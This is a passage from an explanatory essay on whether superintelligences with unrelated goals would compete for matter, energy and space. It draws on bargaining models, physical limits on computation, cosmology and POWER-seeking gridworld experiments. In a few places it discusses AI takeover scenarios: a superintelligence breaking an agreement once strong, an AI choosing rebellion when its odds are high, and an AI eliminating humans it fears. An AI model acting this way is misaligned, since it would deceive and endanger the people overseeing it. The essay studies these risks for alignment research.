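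Plenty also affects how agents view a fight whose outcome they can't predict. Suppose an agent can either take half of everything for certain or gamble on an even chance of all or nothing. If its utility is the square root of its share, the certain half is worth about 0.71 (√0.5) and the gamble is worth 0.5. With linear utility both are worth 0.5, so the agent has no preference until it counts the losses from fighting. Tomasik (2013) uses this kind of reasoning in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* to suggest that agents with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

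Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a similar case. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Two great powers hold 10 units of resources each. Each has an even chance of getting so far ahead that it could take everything, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. They could agree instead to have 5,000 each. With logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so the agreement offers fifty times more than either power would need to accept it. The same calculation for other utilities gives very different answers:

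| Utility rises with | Guaranteed amount as good as the gamble | Chance of winning above which a power refuses an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| The logarithm of resources | 100 | 92 per cent |
| The square root of resources | about 2,550 | 70 per cent |
| Resources themselves (linear) | about 5,000 | 50 per cent |

A power with logarithmic utility would share even with a rival it was very likely to beat, while one with linear utility would want more than half as soon as it became the favourite. Either could still accept an unequal split that reflected its chances. But Forethought points out that the gains from agreement shrink towards zero as one side becomes certain to win. This is a problem for humans who hope to share with a superintelligence, because by the time they negotiate, there may be little doubt about who would win.

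### Goals that a small share can satisfy

Some goals would need so little of an enlarged total that how it was divided would hardly affect whether they were met. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a world economy that could give every human an income of $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare, for 5 per cent of its output. The economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether it gave 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent might then matter much less than whether it gave anything.

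They call goals like these "resource-satiable" and recommend "epsilon-magnanimity", an arrangement that gives such goals the tiny share of resources they need. (Mathematicians use epsilon for a very small quantity.) They restrict this to goals that somebody supports at least slightly and nobody directly opposes, so that only a lack of resources stands in the way. The restriction matters because even modest goals can conflict. For example, two people who each want to own the same hill want very little, but they can't both have it.

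Power may have diminishing returns too. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would prefer guaranteed power over their own life to a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives. This is plausible, but the exceptions tend to be the people who seek power.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply the idea to a conflict over resources between humans and digital minds. They expect that digital minds could eventually be built that get vastly more well-being than humans do from the same resources. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, would then want to give such minds everything, while most humans would rather keep everything themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. For the utilitarian, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything.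 They think humans might also find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds would make total resources so much larger. If resources grew a millionfold, for instance, 0.01 per cent of them would be a hundred times everything there is today.

The compromise looks even better beside a fight. If each side scores its favourite outcome as 1 and the other side's favourite as roughly 0, they compare like this:

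| Outcome | Score for humans | Score for a total utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance that one side gets everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99.99 per cent to digital minds, 0.01 per cent to humans | 0.9 or more | 0.9999 |

The utilitarian's goal here is linear, so only one side needs to have modest wants for both to gain. Shulman and Bostrom say the harder problem is stopping either side from trampling on the other later, when the digital minds may be far more numerous and much faster than the humans.

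### One agent that never has enough

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have satiable goals, and becoming rich could make an agent's wants harder to satisfy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that an agent with several desires will end up spending most of its resources on whichever desire weakens most slowly as it is satisfied. Suppose an agent gets 100 · ln(*x*) points of utility from spending *x* units on comforts, and one point from every unit it spends on shrines to itself. The hundredth unit spent on comforts adds about one point, the same as a unit spent on shrines, so the agent spends everything beyond that on shrines. With only 100 units, it would build no shrines and seem easy to satisfy, but with a million it would spend 999,900 of them on shrines.

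Forethought gives other examples of wants that might never fade, such as collecting galaxies, living for thousands of blissful years or having more and more happy copies of oneself. There is little evidence from people who are already very rich. The same essay estimates that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth earns, so philanthropy doesn't seem to be taking over their spending, though some other linear desire might be.

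The argument would fail for everybody if even one agent like this was strong enough to take what the others had. But the others have something to offer it. Suppose an agent with a linear goal and one that needs only 100 units to be completely satisfied are competing for 10,000 units, and each has an even chance of winning a fight for all of them. If they fight, the modest agent has an even chance of being satisfied, and the linear one can expect 5,000 units on average. If they agree that the modest agent will get 200 units and the linear one 9,800, the modest agent is sure to be satisfied and the linear one gets almost double what it could expect from fighting.

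Forethought describes private bargains of this kind, in which someone who cares more linearly about resources in space insures someone more cautious. The cautious person gives up part of a possible fortune in return for a guaranteed minimum. Bargains could also divide up territory. In Forethought's example, people with ordinary ideas of a good life get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy, which gives both groups nearly everything they want.

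The linear agent would refuse the modest agent's bargain only if it were almost sure to win a fight. If 10,000 units are at stake and the bargain leaves 100 to the modest agent, the linear agent gets 99 per cent of the total by agreeing. It would therefore agree as long as its chance of winning was below 99 per cent, even if fighting used up none of its resources. A superintelligence facing only humans might well have a better chance than that. It might also sign an agreement while it was weak and break it later.

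Two linear agents have much less to offer each other. They might find a use of resources that pleases both, such as a society blissful enough for one and wise enough for the other. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that this could at most double what each gets. If each agent had half the resources, it could achieve half of what it wanted alone, and the best possible combination would give both agents everything they wanted. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that similar goals can make this harder. Two agents that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to trade with each other than either would with an environmentalist.

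Large numbers of linear agents could do better if they shared even a weak goal. In the example from Forethought's paper, a million people own a galaxy each. Each person can use it to run simulations of themselves, or for something everyone values a thousandth as much, such as flourishing civilisations. If they act separately, they all simulate themselves. If they all switch to the shared goal, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something one thousandth as valuable to them, and is a thousand times better off. Everyone would be tempted to carry on simulating while the others switch, so the arrangement needs some way to make people contribute. With only two owners, switching would leave each with one five-hundredth of the value they had before. A few superintelligences with no goal in common would gain nothing from it.

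Anyone who designs such an agent might be able to choose how quickly extra resources lose value to it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that they would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100. Such an AI might have goals its makers never intended and still prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. The protection would depend on the odds. An AI whose utility was the square root of its money would prefer the gamble once its chance of winning the $100 rose above 63 per cent. Forethought accepts that the proposal wouldn't work on an AI that was nearly certain to succeed. The proposal also depends on training producing the intended attitude to risk, and we couldn't infer from it what an agent made by someone else would want.

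### Growth that copies could use up

An agent that could copy itself might quickly turn plenty back into scarcity. A 1,000-fold increase in wealth makes everyone 1,000 times richer only if the population does not grow. If the population doubled ten times, everyone would be back roughly where they started. Humans would need centuries for this, but a population of digital minds that doubled every month would need ten months.

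Expanding into space wouldn't keep up with a population that keeps doubling. A comment in *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's discussion of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the reason. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light, while a population can double at regular intervals. For the volume to double, the time since departure has to increase by about 26 per cent. So a century after departure the next doubling takes 26 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. The copies would still double every month if they had enough resources to run on.

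Shulman and Bostrom think competition between digital workers could push their wages down to the cost of running them, which might be too little to keep a human alive. If each new mind also had a claim on public funds, the combined claims would be "effectively insatiable", even if each mind wanted very little. An equal basic income for everyone would then fall below what a human needs.

The usual reply is to limit copying. Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough to support it decently and permanently. New minds would then share what their creators owned, and nobody else would become poorer. Shulman and Bostrom argue that we would accept such a rule for ourselves if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. This seems reasonable, but if even a few agents ignore the rule and keep copying, their descendants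 will become the majority. Bostrom and colleagues think that preventing this would require global coordination where new minds can support themselves.

Whether superintelligences would create this problem depends on what their copies would want. If an agent's only goal is for 32 paperclips to exist, a million copies of it all want the same 32 paperclips. The copies take up room while they run, but have no reason to keep running if they aren't useful. If each copy wants 32 paperclips of its own, or wants to survive for its own sake, demand grows with the population. A satiable goal leaves enough for others only if the agent doesn't multiply, or if the same outcome satisfies all its copies.

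### Having more than the others

Making everybody's tower a thousand times taller wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the tallest tower in the world. Economists call such things positional goods, because their value depends on how much one has compared with others. Drexler admits that they limit his argument, but thinks plenty still helps somewhat. Great inequality could persist while even the poorest lived extremely well, which may make the inequality easier to tolerate.

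How much plenty helps depends on how much an agent cares about its position. Suppose its value is:

*V* = doublings of its own holdings + *s* × doublings of its lead over the other party

Here *s* is how much an agent cares about its lead relative to its own holdings. If the parties share 1,000-fold growth equally, neither has a lead, and the growth is worth about 10 to each. If one takes 90 per cent, it has nine times as much as the other, a lead of about 3.2 doublings, so its value is 10.8 + 3.2*s*. Taking 90 per cent instead of half therefore adds 0.8 + 3.2*s*, which reaches 10 only when *s* is about 2.9. Even an agent that cares twice as much about its lead as about its own holdings would gain more from the growth than from taking the larger share. But equally shared growth would be worth nothing to an agent that cares only about its lead, as one of the smiths did earlier.

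People often avoid this kind of rivalry by comparing themselves on different measures, so that one neighbour can have the best roses and another the fastest car. Superintelligences might do the same, or might not care how they rank against others at all. But Forethought mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has, and humans could build machines that want the same kind of thing.

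### When a neighbour's strength is a threat

Even an agent that isn't vain can care how much it has compared with others. If its neighbour might attack, how much it needs depends on how much the neighbour has. An agent that would otherwise be content with one planet may then want a galaxy because its neighbour controls one.

Drexler answers that defence can be stable even between very unequal parties, so that one party's resources "need not threaten the security of another". He does not argue for this in the essay. He says the subject is beyond its scope and deserves more investigation, but is central to whether Paretotopian outcomes are possible. He also concedes that agents who value power over others for its own sake remain a problem.

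Suppose an attacker needs more than *k* times the defender's resources to win. If *k* is 3, both parties are safe as long as neither has more than three times as much as the other. If *k* is less than 1, two parties with equal resources are both in danger, because either could win by attacking. In Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, the digital minds would have 9,999 times as much as the humans, so the humans would be safe only if *k* were at least 9,999. Multiplying both sides' resources by 1,000 wouldn't make the humans safer, because the ratio would stay the same.

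However, a weak party may not need to be able to win a war. Conquering the humans in that compromise would gain the digital minds only another 0.01 per cent or so of the resources, and they would end up with less if the war used up more than that. A party with a small share therefore needs to do only a little damage to make taking it a bad idea. This should deter an attacker that wants the humans' resources. It wouldn't deter one that feared what the humans might build next, which is the motive Soares gave for killing people whose resources were hardly worth having.

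Better defences could also make matters worse. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their defences against nuclear weapons. Forethought explains that the purpose was to keep both sides vulnerable, so that neither would be tempted to strike first. An impenetrable shield would protect its owner, but would also let the owner attack without fear of retaliation. Both sides would be secure only if they got shields at about the same time.

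A commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* worried that several powers expanding into space side by side would risk war, threats and a wasteful race to use up the resources there. The commenter would rather have the United States and China build one superintelligence together. A single superintelligence would have no rival, but everyone would depend on what it wanted. If there were several, each would have to judge how dangerous the others were. An agent that knew its neighbour wanted only one planet would have much less to fear than one that had to guess what its neighbour wanted.

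## What any agent would need, and how much of it there is

An agent may have some idea of what its neighbour needs even if it can't tell what the neighbour wants. Whatever its goal, a superintelligence needs matter to be made of, energy to act, somewhere for the resulting heat to go, space to occupy, and time to carry out its plans. If every agent needs these five things, and physics fixes how much of each there is, then superintelligences might compete for a fixed supply whether they want theorems or paperclips.

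### Five needs

| | What an agent can do with it | Is it rival? | When might an agent have enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | Build computers, tools, copies of itself, defences and spacecraft | Yes, though a later user can recycle it | When it has built what it wants |
| Usable energy | Run, repair and launch these things | Yes, and nobody can use it twice | When it has nothing left to run or repair |
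| Somewhere to dump heat | Keep machines cool enough to work | Yes around a crowded star, hardly at all in empty space | When it stops using energy |
| Time | Finish long projects, or work slowly and save energy | No, but being first is | When the project is finished |
| Position | Collect light, exchange messages quickly, guard a route | Yes | Often after getting one good place |

How much an agent needs depends on what it is doing. A telescope takes a finite amount of glass, and a search for a proof ends if the agent finds one, but there is always another digit of pi to calculate. An agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible never has enough matter. The amount an agent needs for defence also depends on its neighbours.

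*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper about why we see no aliens, applies Bostrom's argument even to agents that value actions for their own sake. Any action with a noticeable effect changes information somewhere, and that takes resources too.

Some possible agents would want little or none of these things, and they wouldn't compete with anybody. An agent whose only wish was for 7 to be prime would have no reason to do anything, because 7 is already prime. One that wanted to switch itself off would need very little, and only once. An agent with a goal in the world that isn't yet securely achieved needs at least a little matter and energy, but it doesn't necessarily want all there is. A mind that liked quiet contemplation, for example, might be happy inside an asteroid.

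*General AI* (2017), a short blog post, doubts that AIs would care most about computing. It suggests that the AIs still around in the distant future will be those best at surviving and copying themselves. In that case, contented agents might be common at first and rare later.

Even a frugal agent may need a lot in total if it wants to last a long time. The energy that a star like the Sun gives out in its lifetime could, if stored, sustain eight billion people at 100 watts each for about 5 × 10²⁴ years. This would be enough for nearly any purpose except living forever. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, conclude that it is implausible for life made of matter to last forever in any universe. An agent that wanted to exist for as long as possible could therefore always benefit from more energy, however little it used each year.

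### What a kilogram can do

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, works out the most that a one-kilogram computer the size of a laptop could do, whatever its design. In quantum mechanics, a system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy it has, the shorter that time is. If *E* is the computer's energy and *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, its speed obeys:

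operations per second ≤ 2*E* / π*ħ*

One kilogram of matter is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (by *E* = *mc*²), which allows a computer of that mass to perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The number of states the computer could be in limits its memory to about 10³¹ bits.

Nobody is likely to build this machine. To use all its memory, it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also be hard to cool, because even at one error per ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the entire output of the Sun. Lloyd thinks a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform something like 10⁴⁰ operations per second, and could store up to about 10²⁵ bits if each atomic nucleus held one.

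Laptops stored about 10¹⁰ bits when Lloyd wrote. An agent with similar machines could multiply its memory by 10¹⁵ without acquiring more matter, so for a long time it could improve its engineering instead. But once its machines were as good as physics allows, it could compute faster only by getting more mass and energy. Under known physics, extra matter would remain useful to an agent that still wanted more computing, however good its technology became.

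### Paying to forget

A computer has to use up energy when it loses information, but not simply because it is thinking. Lloyd explains a result due to the physicist Rolf Landauer. If a machine resets a memory cell to 0, whether the cell held a 0 or a 1, the difference between the two has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least energy this can take is:

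*E* = *k* · *T* · ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, about the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, a hundredth as much.

Some operations, called reversible, lose no information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can work out the input from the output. AND loses information because it gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation with reversible operations alone. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs its steps backwards until it returns to its starting state. In principle it can then put the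 energy it used back in the battery.

Real machines would still need some energy because, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, a computer has to erase bits to clear memory for new results and to correct its errors. It also wastes less energy if it runs slowly. An agent in no hurry could therefore do a lot of thinking with little energy, but it would need plenty of memory and time. Two such agents might be willing to share a star's light but still both want its matter for memory.

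Keeping cool also takes up space. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a cold one has to be very large. To give off heat as fast as the Sun does, a sphere at 300 K would need a radius of about 260 million kilometres, a little beyond the orbit of Mars. At 150 K each erasure would take half as much energy, but the sphere would need 16 times the area and would reach past Jupiter. If another agent built a larger sphere around it, some of the outer sphere's heat would radiate inward.

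### The largest prize nearby

The Sun contains more than 99 per cent of the matter in the solar system. It is eight light minutes from Earth, while the next star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light years away. An agent that wanted only power could surround the Sun with collectors. But an agent with reversible computers would need much more mass to build them than energy to run them, so it might prefer to take the Sun apart for material.

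Gravity holds the Sun together, and pulling it apart would take roughly as much energy as the Sun gives out in 20 million years. Anyone who wanted to finish in 10,000 years would have to supply energy about 2,000 times as fast as the Sun does. The Sun has enough hydrogen to fuel the work, since fusing one kilogram releases enough energy to lift about 3,000 kilograms off its surface. We don't know whether anyone could build enough reactors or get rid of so much waste heat.

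It is also unclear which agents would have a reason to do this. One possible reason is to stop the Sun from wasting its fuel. But Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a star like the Sun loses only about 0.07 per cent of its mass by shining, which would hardly matter to an agent that could turn any kind of matter into energy. An agent in a race has a better reason, because the side with the larger computer may develop better technology first. A lone agent could put up a few collectors, too thin for anyone on Earth to notice, and send spacecraft to dismantle other stars, which might delay it by only a few years.

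There is far more beyond the solar system. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates how much power a civilisation could collect at each scale:

| Source | Watts |
|---|---|
| Everything humanity uses now | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| All the galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |

Zimmermann's account of resources applies even to the universe as a whole, because how much matter is available depends on what an agent can use. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that spacecraft launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms of planets and other solid matter. The stars within the same distance add up to about 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms. All matter in that range adds up to 2.3 × 10⁵² kilograms, but 85 per cent of it is dark matter, and nobody knows what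 that is. An agent that could use all this matter would have about 85,000 times as much as one that could use only solid matter.

### Galaxies that are slipping away

Ord estimates that a signal sent now at the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes its lower figure of four billion, cited earlier, from a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg. The estimates differ partly because spacecraft are slower than light. On the 2013 paper's assumptions, craft launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light would get about 13 billion light years, compared with 16.5 billion for light, and would reach about half the volume. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different ways of counting galaxies.

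The total shrinks because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding. Ord's calculations assume that the expansion will settle into a pattern in which distances double every 12 billion years. Suppose it had already done so, and imagine tracing a light signal on a map of where the galaxies are today. In the first 12 billion years the signal would cover about 8.7 billion light years on the map. In the next 12 billion it would cover only half as much, because every stretch of the map would by then correspond to twice the distance. Its total progress would be:

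8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 + … ≈ 17.3 billion light years

The signal could travel for ever without getting past this point. (The actual limit is 16.5 billion because space is currently expanding slightly faster than in this example.) A signal sent later misses the beginning of the series, so it reaches fewer galaxies. Ord calculates how many a civilisation would lose by waiting:

| Delay | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|
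| 1 million years | 0.02 per cent |
| 100 million years | 2 per cent |
| 1 billion years | 20 per cent |
| 10 billion years | 80 per cent |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 that gravity holds together in our Local Group |

About three galaxies become unreachable each year, but this is only about one in five billion of those still within reach, and Ord sees no real reason to rush. The volume a fleet can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so ships that were one per cent faster would reach about three per cent more volume, enough to make up for a delay of well over 100 million years.

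A rival changes the calculation. If two fleets leave the same place at the same speed, the one that leaves a year earlier arrives first everywhere, although the other could have reached almost exactly as many galaxies. The two agents would therefore compete to be first even if the total within reach weren't shrinking. A fleet that leaves later can still arrive first if it is faster. At 99.1 per cent of the speed of light, it would overtake a fleet that had left a year earlier at 99 per cent in less than 1,000 years.

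Some agents would have no use for the most distant galaxies. A ship that goes more than half the maximum reachable distance can never send a message home, so an agent that wanted reports from its explorers could use only an eighth of the reachable volume. An agent that needed all its parts to stay in contact permanently would gain little by expanding beyond its own cluster of galaxies.

### Sleeping until it gets cold

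If erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, an agent that wants to compute as much as possible might do well to wait, because the radiation that fills space cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will stop cooling in about 1.4 trillion years, at less than 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. At that temperature, a joule will be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it is now. They suggest that advanced civilisations may already have spread out, secured the matter they need and gone dormant, which would explain why we don't see any. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the habit some animals have of sleeping through hot summers.

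Sandberg and colleagues expect a smaller gain in practice, because other limits begin to matter at around 10⁻⁸ K. Even cooling to that temperature would multiply the number of erasures by about 300 million. With the full multiplier, the Earth's mass would provide more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. An agent with modest goals might then stay where it is and wait. It would still need to guard its resources, and Sandberg and colleagues expect sleeping civilisations to leave machines behind to stop newcomers from using them up.

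Charles Bennett, who had worked out how to compute reversibly, was among those who disagreed. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation can erase bits without putting its waste heat into the background radiation. If it has a hot block and a cold one, it can run an engine between them, use the work to erase bits and leave the waste heat in the cold block, until both blocks are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the blocks are from that final state, not on the temperature of space. Today's universe is full of hot stars and cold planets, so a civilisation doesn't need to wait for space to cool.

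Waiting would help only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it to one temperature. If the background then cooled to half that temperature, a civilisation that waited until the end could erase about twelve times as many bits as one that used the temperature difference in ten equal steps as the background cooled. This assumes a simplified model, and Bennett and colleagues aren't sure waiting would still help in a more realistic one.

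Both sides accept Landauer's rule and consider agents that want to do as much computing or other work as they can. One side predicts a very long sleep and the other predicts no sleep until everything is used up, because they make different assumptions about where the heat could go. If experts can disagree this much about an agent whose goal they have specified, we should be wary of detailed predictions about agents whose goals we don't know. The two sides do agree that an agent with the specified goal would want to control a great deal of matter. Bennett and colleagues add another reason for this, because inert matter could be made into containers that trap some of the background radiation and provide somewhere new to put waste heat.

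### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart expects advanced minds to lose interest in spreading out. Under his transcension hypothesis, they move into ever smaller and denser places, where they can think faster and more efficiently, and end up in something like a black hole. If he is right, superintelligences might leave most of the universe alone.

Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter squeezed into a black hole could still perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, the same as before, but its memory would fall from about 10³¹ bits to about 4 × 10¹⁶. A message could cross it in about the time it takes to flip one bit, which would help such a mind with problems where each step depends on the last. Nobody knows whether a black hole could compute, and a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

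Even a physically small mind might want a lot of matter. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, and its lifetime with the cube. Doubling its mass would give it four times the memory and eight times the lifetime, whereas two separate black holes would have only twice the memory of one and would last no longer. A mind that used a black hole as its computer might therefore want the Sun's matter more than one that ran on ordinary computers. It could also decide that it was already large enough, since messages take longer to cross a bigger black hole. Smart's idea gives us a reason to doubt that advanced minds would spread across the galaxies, but not to doubt that they would want matter.

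### What new physics could change

The number of reachable galaxies depends on dark energy, which is whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that the distance light can travel from now on is limited only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number called *w*, which is −1 if dark energy's density never changes, as Ord assumes. According to Heyl's *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, the limit on travel disappears if *w* is −1/3 or more.

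Recent maps of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) suggest that dark energy may be changing. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) puts the evidence at two standard deviations using DESI data alone and about three when combined with other observations. Physicists usually want five before they announce a discovery. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) reports compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, and one of the models it examines favours a future in which the universe may collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) fits a model in which the universe ends at the age of 33 billion years, about 19 billion years from now.

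The evidence that dark energy is changing may also have a more ordinary explanation. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated universes in which matter was unevenly spread and dark energy was constant on average. One of their 20 imaginary observers would still have measured a change in dark energy consistent with DESI's. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, think the main task now is to tell new physics apart from systematic errors.

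If the acceleration stopped for good, waiting might not put any galaxies permanently out of reach. If the universe were going to collapse in 19 billion years, agents could not sleep until it got colder, and every long project would have to finish before the collapse. Krauss and Starkman mention that gravity might let life or information pass into newly formed "baby universes". If agents could do this, even the largest totals here might be too small.

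A better theory of dark energy would not change nearby measurements such as the Sun's mass or the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that the Earth receives. Endless galaxies would not help two agents that both needed the Sun's matter this century, and no physics will let the same atoms be a living forest and a bank of computers at the same time. But new physics could change which resources agents want. A superintelligence that found something better than starlight might care as little about the Sun as lamp makers now do about whale oil. It might also find a use for something humans have never thought of guarding, as bomb-builders did with the uranium that potters used in glazes.

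## Whether agents with unrelated goals become rivals

Two agents that both run on starlight might never interfere with each other. The smith and the gardener had nothing to compete for until the smith needed water. We can't inspect a pair of superintelligences to find out whether their needs would overlap as little as those two's or as much as those of two smiths, so researchers have built small artificial worlds, put agents in them, and varied the agents' goals and the supply of resources.

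### An average over goals

Several of these models use a quantity called POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. An agent's POWER in a given state is the average value it could obtain from there, taken over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average over goals of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here a goal is a reward function *R*, which assigns points to every state. *V*(*s*) is the total the agent would collect, starting from state *s*, if it pursued that goal as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies points by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, so later points count for less. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets the points for its starting state whatever it does. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, so an agent that could always collect one point per step would have a POWER of 1.

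Suppose an agent cares almost entirely about its next step, and every state is worth a random number of points between 0 and 1. If the agent can move to *n* states, the best of them is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Its POWER is therefore 1/2 with one available state, 2/3 with two and 4/5 with four. More options mean more POWER, at least for this set of goals. A different set could give different numbers, and Gallow and Tarsney disagreed about this problem.

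### When both players could win

In a 2021 project supervised by Alexander Turner, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players. He defined a player's POWER as the best score it could expect if the others kept their current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. He proved that in a constant-sum game the players' POWER adds up to at least the constant total, and equals it only when every player is making the best reply to the others (a Nash equilibrium).

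In matching pennies, the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets 0. If Bob always calls heads and Alice always calls tails, Bob wins every round, but Alice could win every round by switching to heads, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both call at random, neither can do better than an even chance, and the sum falls to 1. Two beginners at chess are similar to the first case, because an expert could take over from either of them and win.

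Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. But in his theorem, chances to profit from an opponent's mistakes become scarce, and no resource has to run short. The theorem also assumes that the players' interests are exactly opposed, so we can't use it to determine whether agents with unrelated goals would end up opposed.

In games at the other extreme, all players receive the same payoff. Stavrianos suspects, but does not prove, that each player then has the maximum possible POWER. This can be true only if the players coordinate. For example, two drivers who want to avoid a collision share a payoff, but if each picks a side of the road at random, neither can have better than an even chance of avoiding one. If both keep left, each has a POWER of 1, and neither has gained it at the other's expense.

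Unrelated goals fall somewhere between these extremes. In this range, adding up the agents' POWER is open to Demski's objection that the total depends on the scale used for each agent. A correlation avoids this problem because doubling all of one agent's points doesn't change it.

### Nine squares

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo measured such a correlation in a series of posts on LessWrong in 2022. Their simplest world is a three-by-three grid with two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Each agent can be on any of the nine squares, including the one the other is on, so there are 81 joint states. The agents move at the same time, and each agent's goal assigns every joint state a random score between 0 and 1.

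The human learns first. For each goal, it works out the best policy (a rule for what to do in every state) while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze that policy and let the AI work out its own best policy against it. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and average what each agent obtains from each state. They chose this order because they assume a powerful AI would learn so fast that humans would seem to stand still. The human never adapts to the trained AI, so its POWER may be lower than what it could obtain by updating its policy.

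When both agents have the same goal, the correlation between their POWER across the 81 states is necessarily 1, because they collect the same points at the same moments. The human is best off when both are in the centre, where they have the most options. It is better off with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI makes better use of the extra options.

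When the goals are independent, the correlation is about −0.5. The human now does best in the centre with the AI in a corner. The AI also does best in the centre, but the human's position hardly affects how well it does, apparently because it can exploit the human's fixed policy from almost anywhere. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" and expect agents like these to compete even though their final goals are unrelated.

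That is a surprising result for a world in which the agents can walk through each other and nothing ever gets used up.

### Music and lamps

This happens because each agent's goal assigns points to joint states, so the agent cares about the other's position as well as its own. Harris and Suo note that whenever the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards.

A smaller example shows how this produces rivalry. A human and an AI share a room. The human chooses one of two pieces of music, and the AI chooses a lamp. Each gives every combination of music and lamp a random score between 0 and 1. The human picks the music with the better average score, without knowing which lamp the AI will choose, and the AI then picks the lamp it likes best with that music. The average scores depend on how many lamps there are:

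| Lamps available to the AI | Same goals: each agent | Unrelated goals: human | Unrelated goals: AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

If the AI and the human have the same goals, the extra lamp benefits both. If their goals are unrelated, it helps the AI but harms the human, who can no longer tell what the music will be combined with. The AI has nothing against the human and has taken nothing from them, but their tastes differ and the room can be only one way at a time.

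But if the human cared only about the music, they would score 0.67 with either number of lamps. Similarly, if each agent's points on the grid depended only on its own square, neither agent's POWER would depend on where the other was. Since the 81 states pair every human position with every AI position, the correlation would be exactly zero.

So the result for the nine squares depends on what the unrelated goals are about. It is a reasonable warning about agents that each care how the whole world is arranged, including the parts where the others live, but it gives no reason to expect rivalry between agents that each care about a different planet and can't affect the others' planets. Such agents might still compete for fuel, which the grid doesn't include, as instrumental convergence predicts.

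### Blocking the corridor

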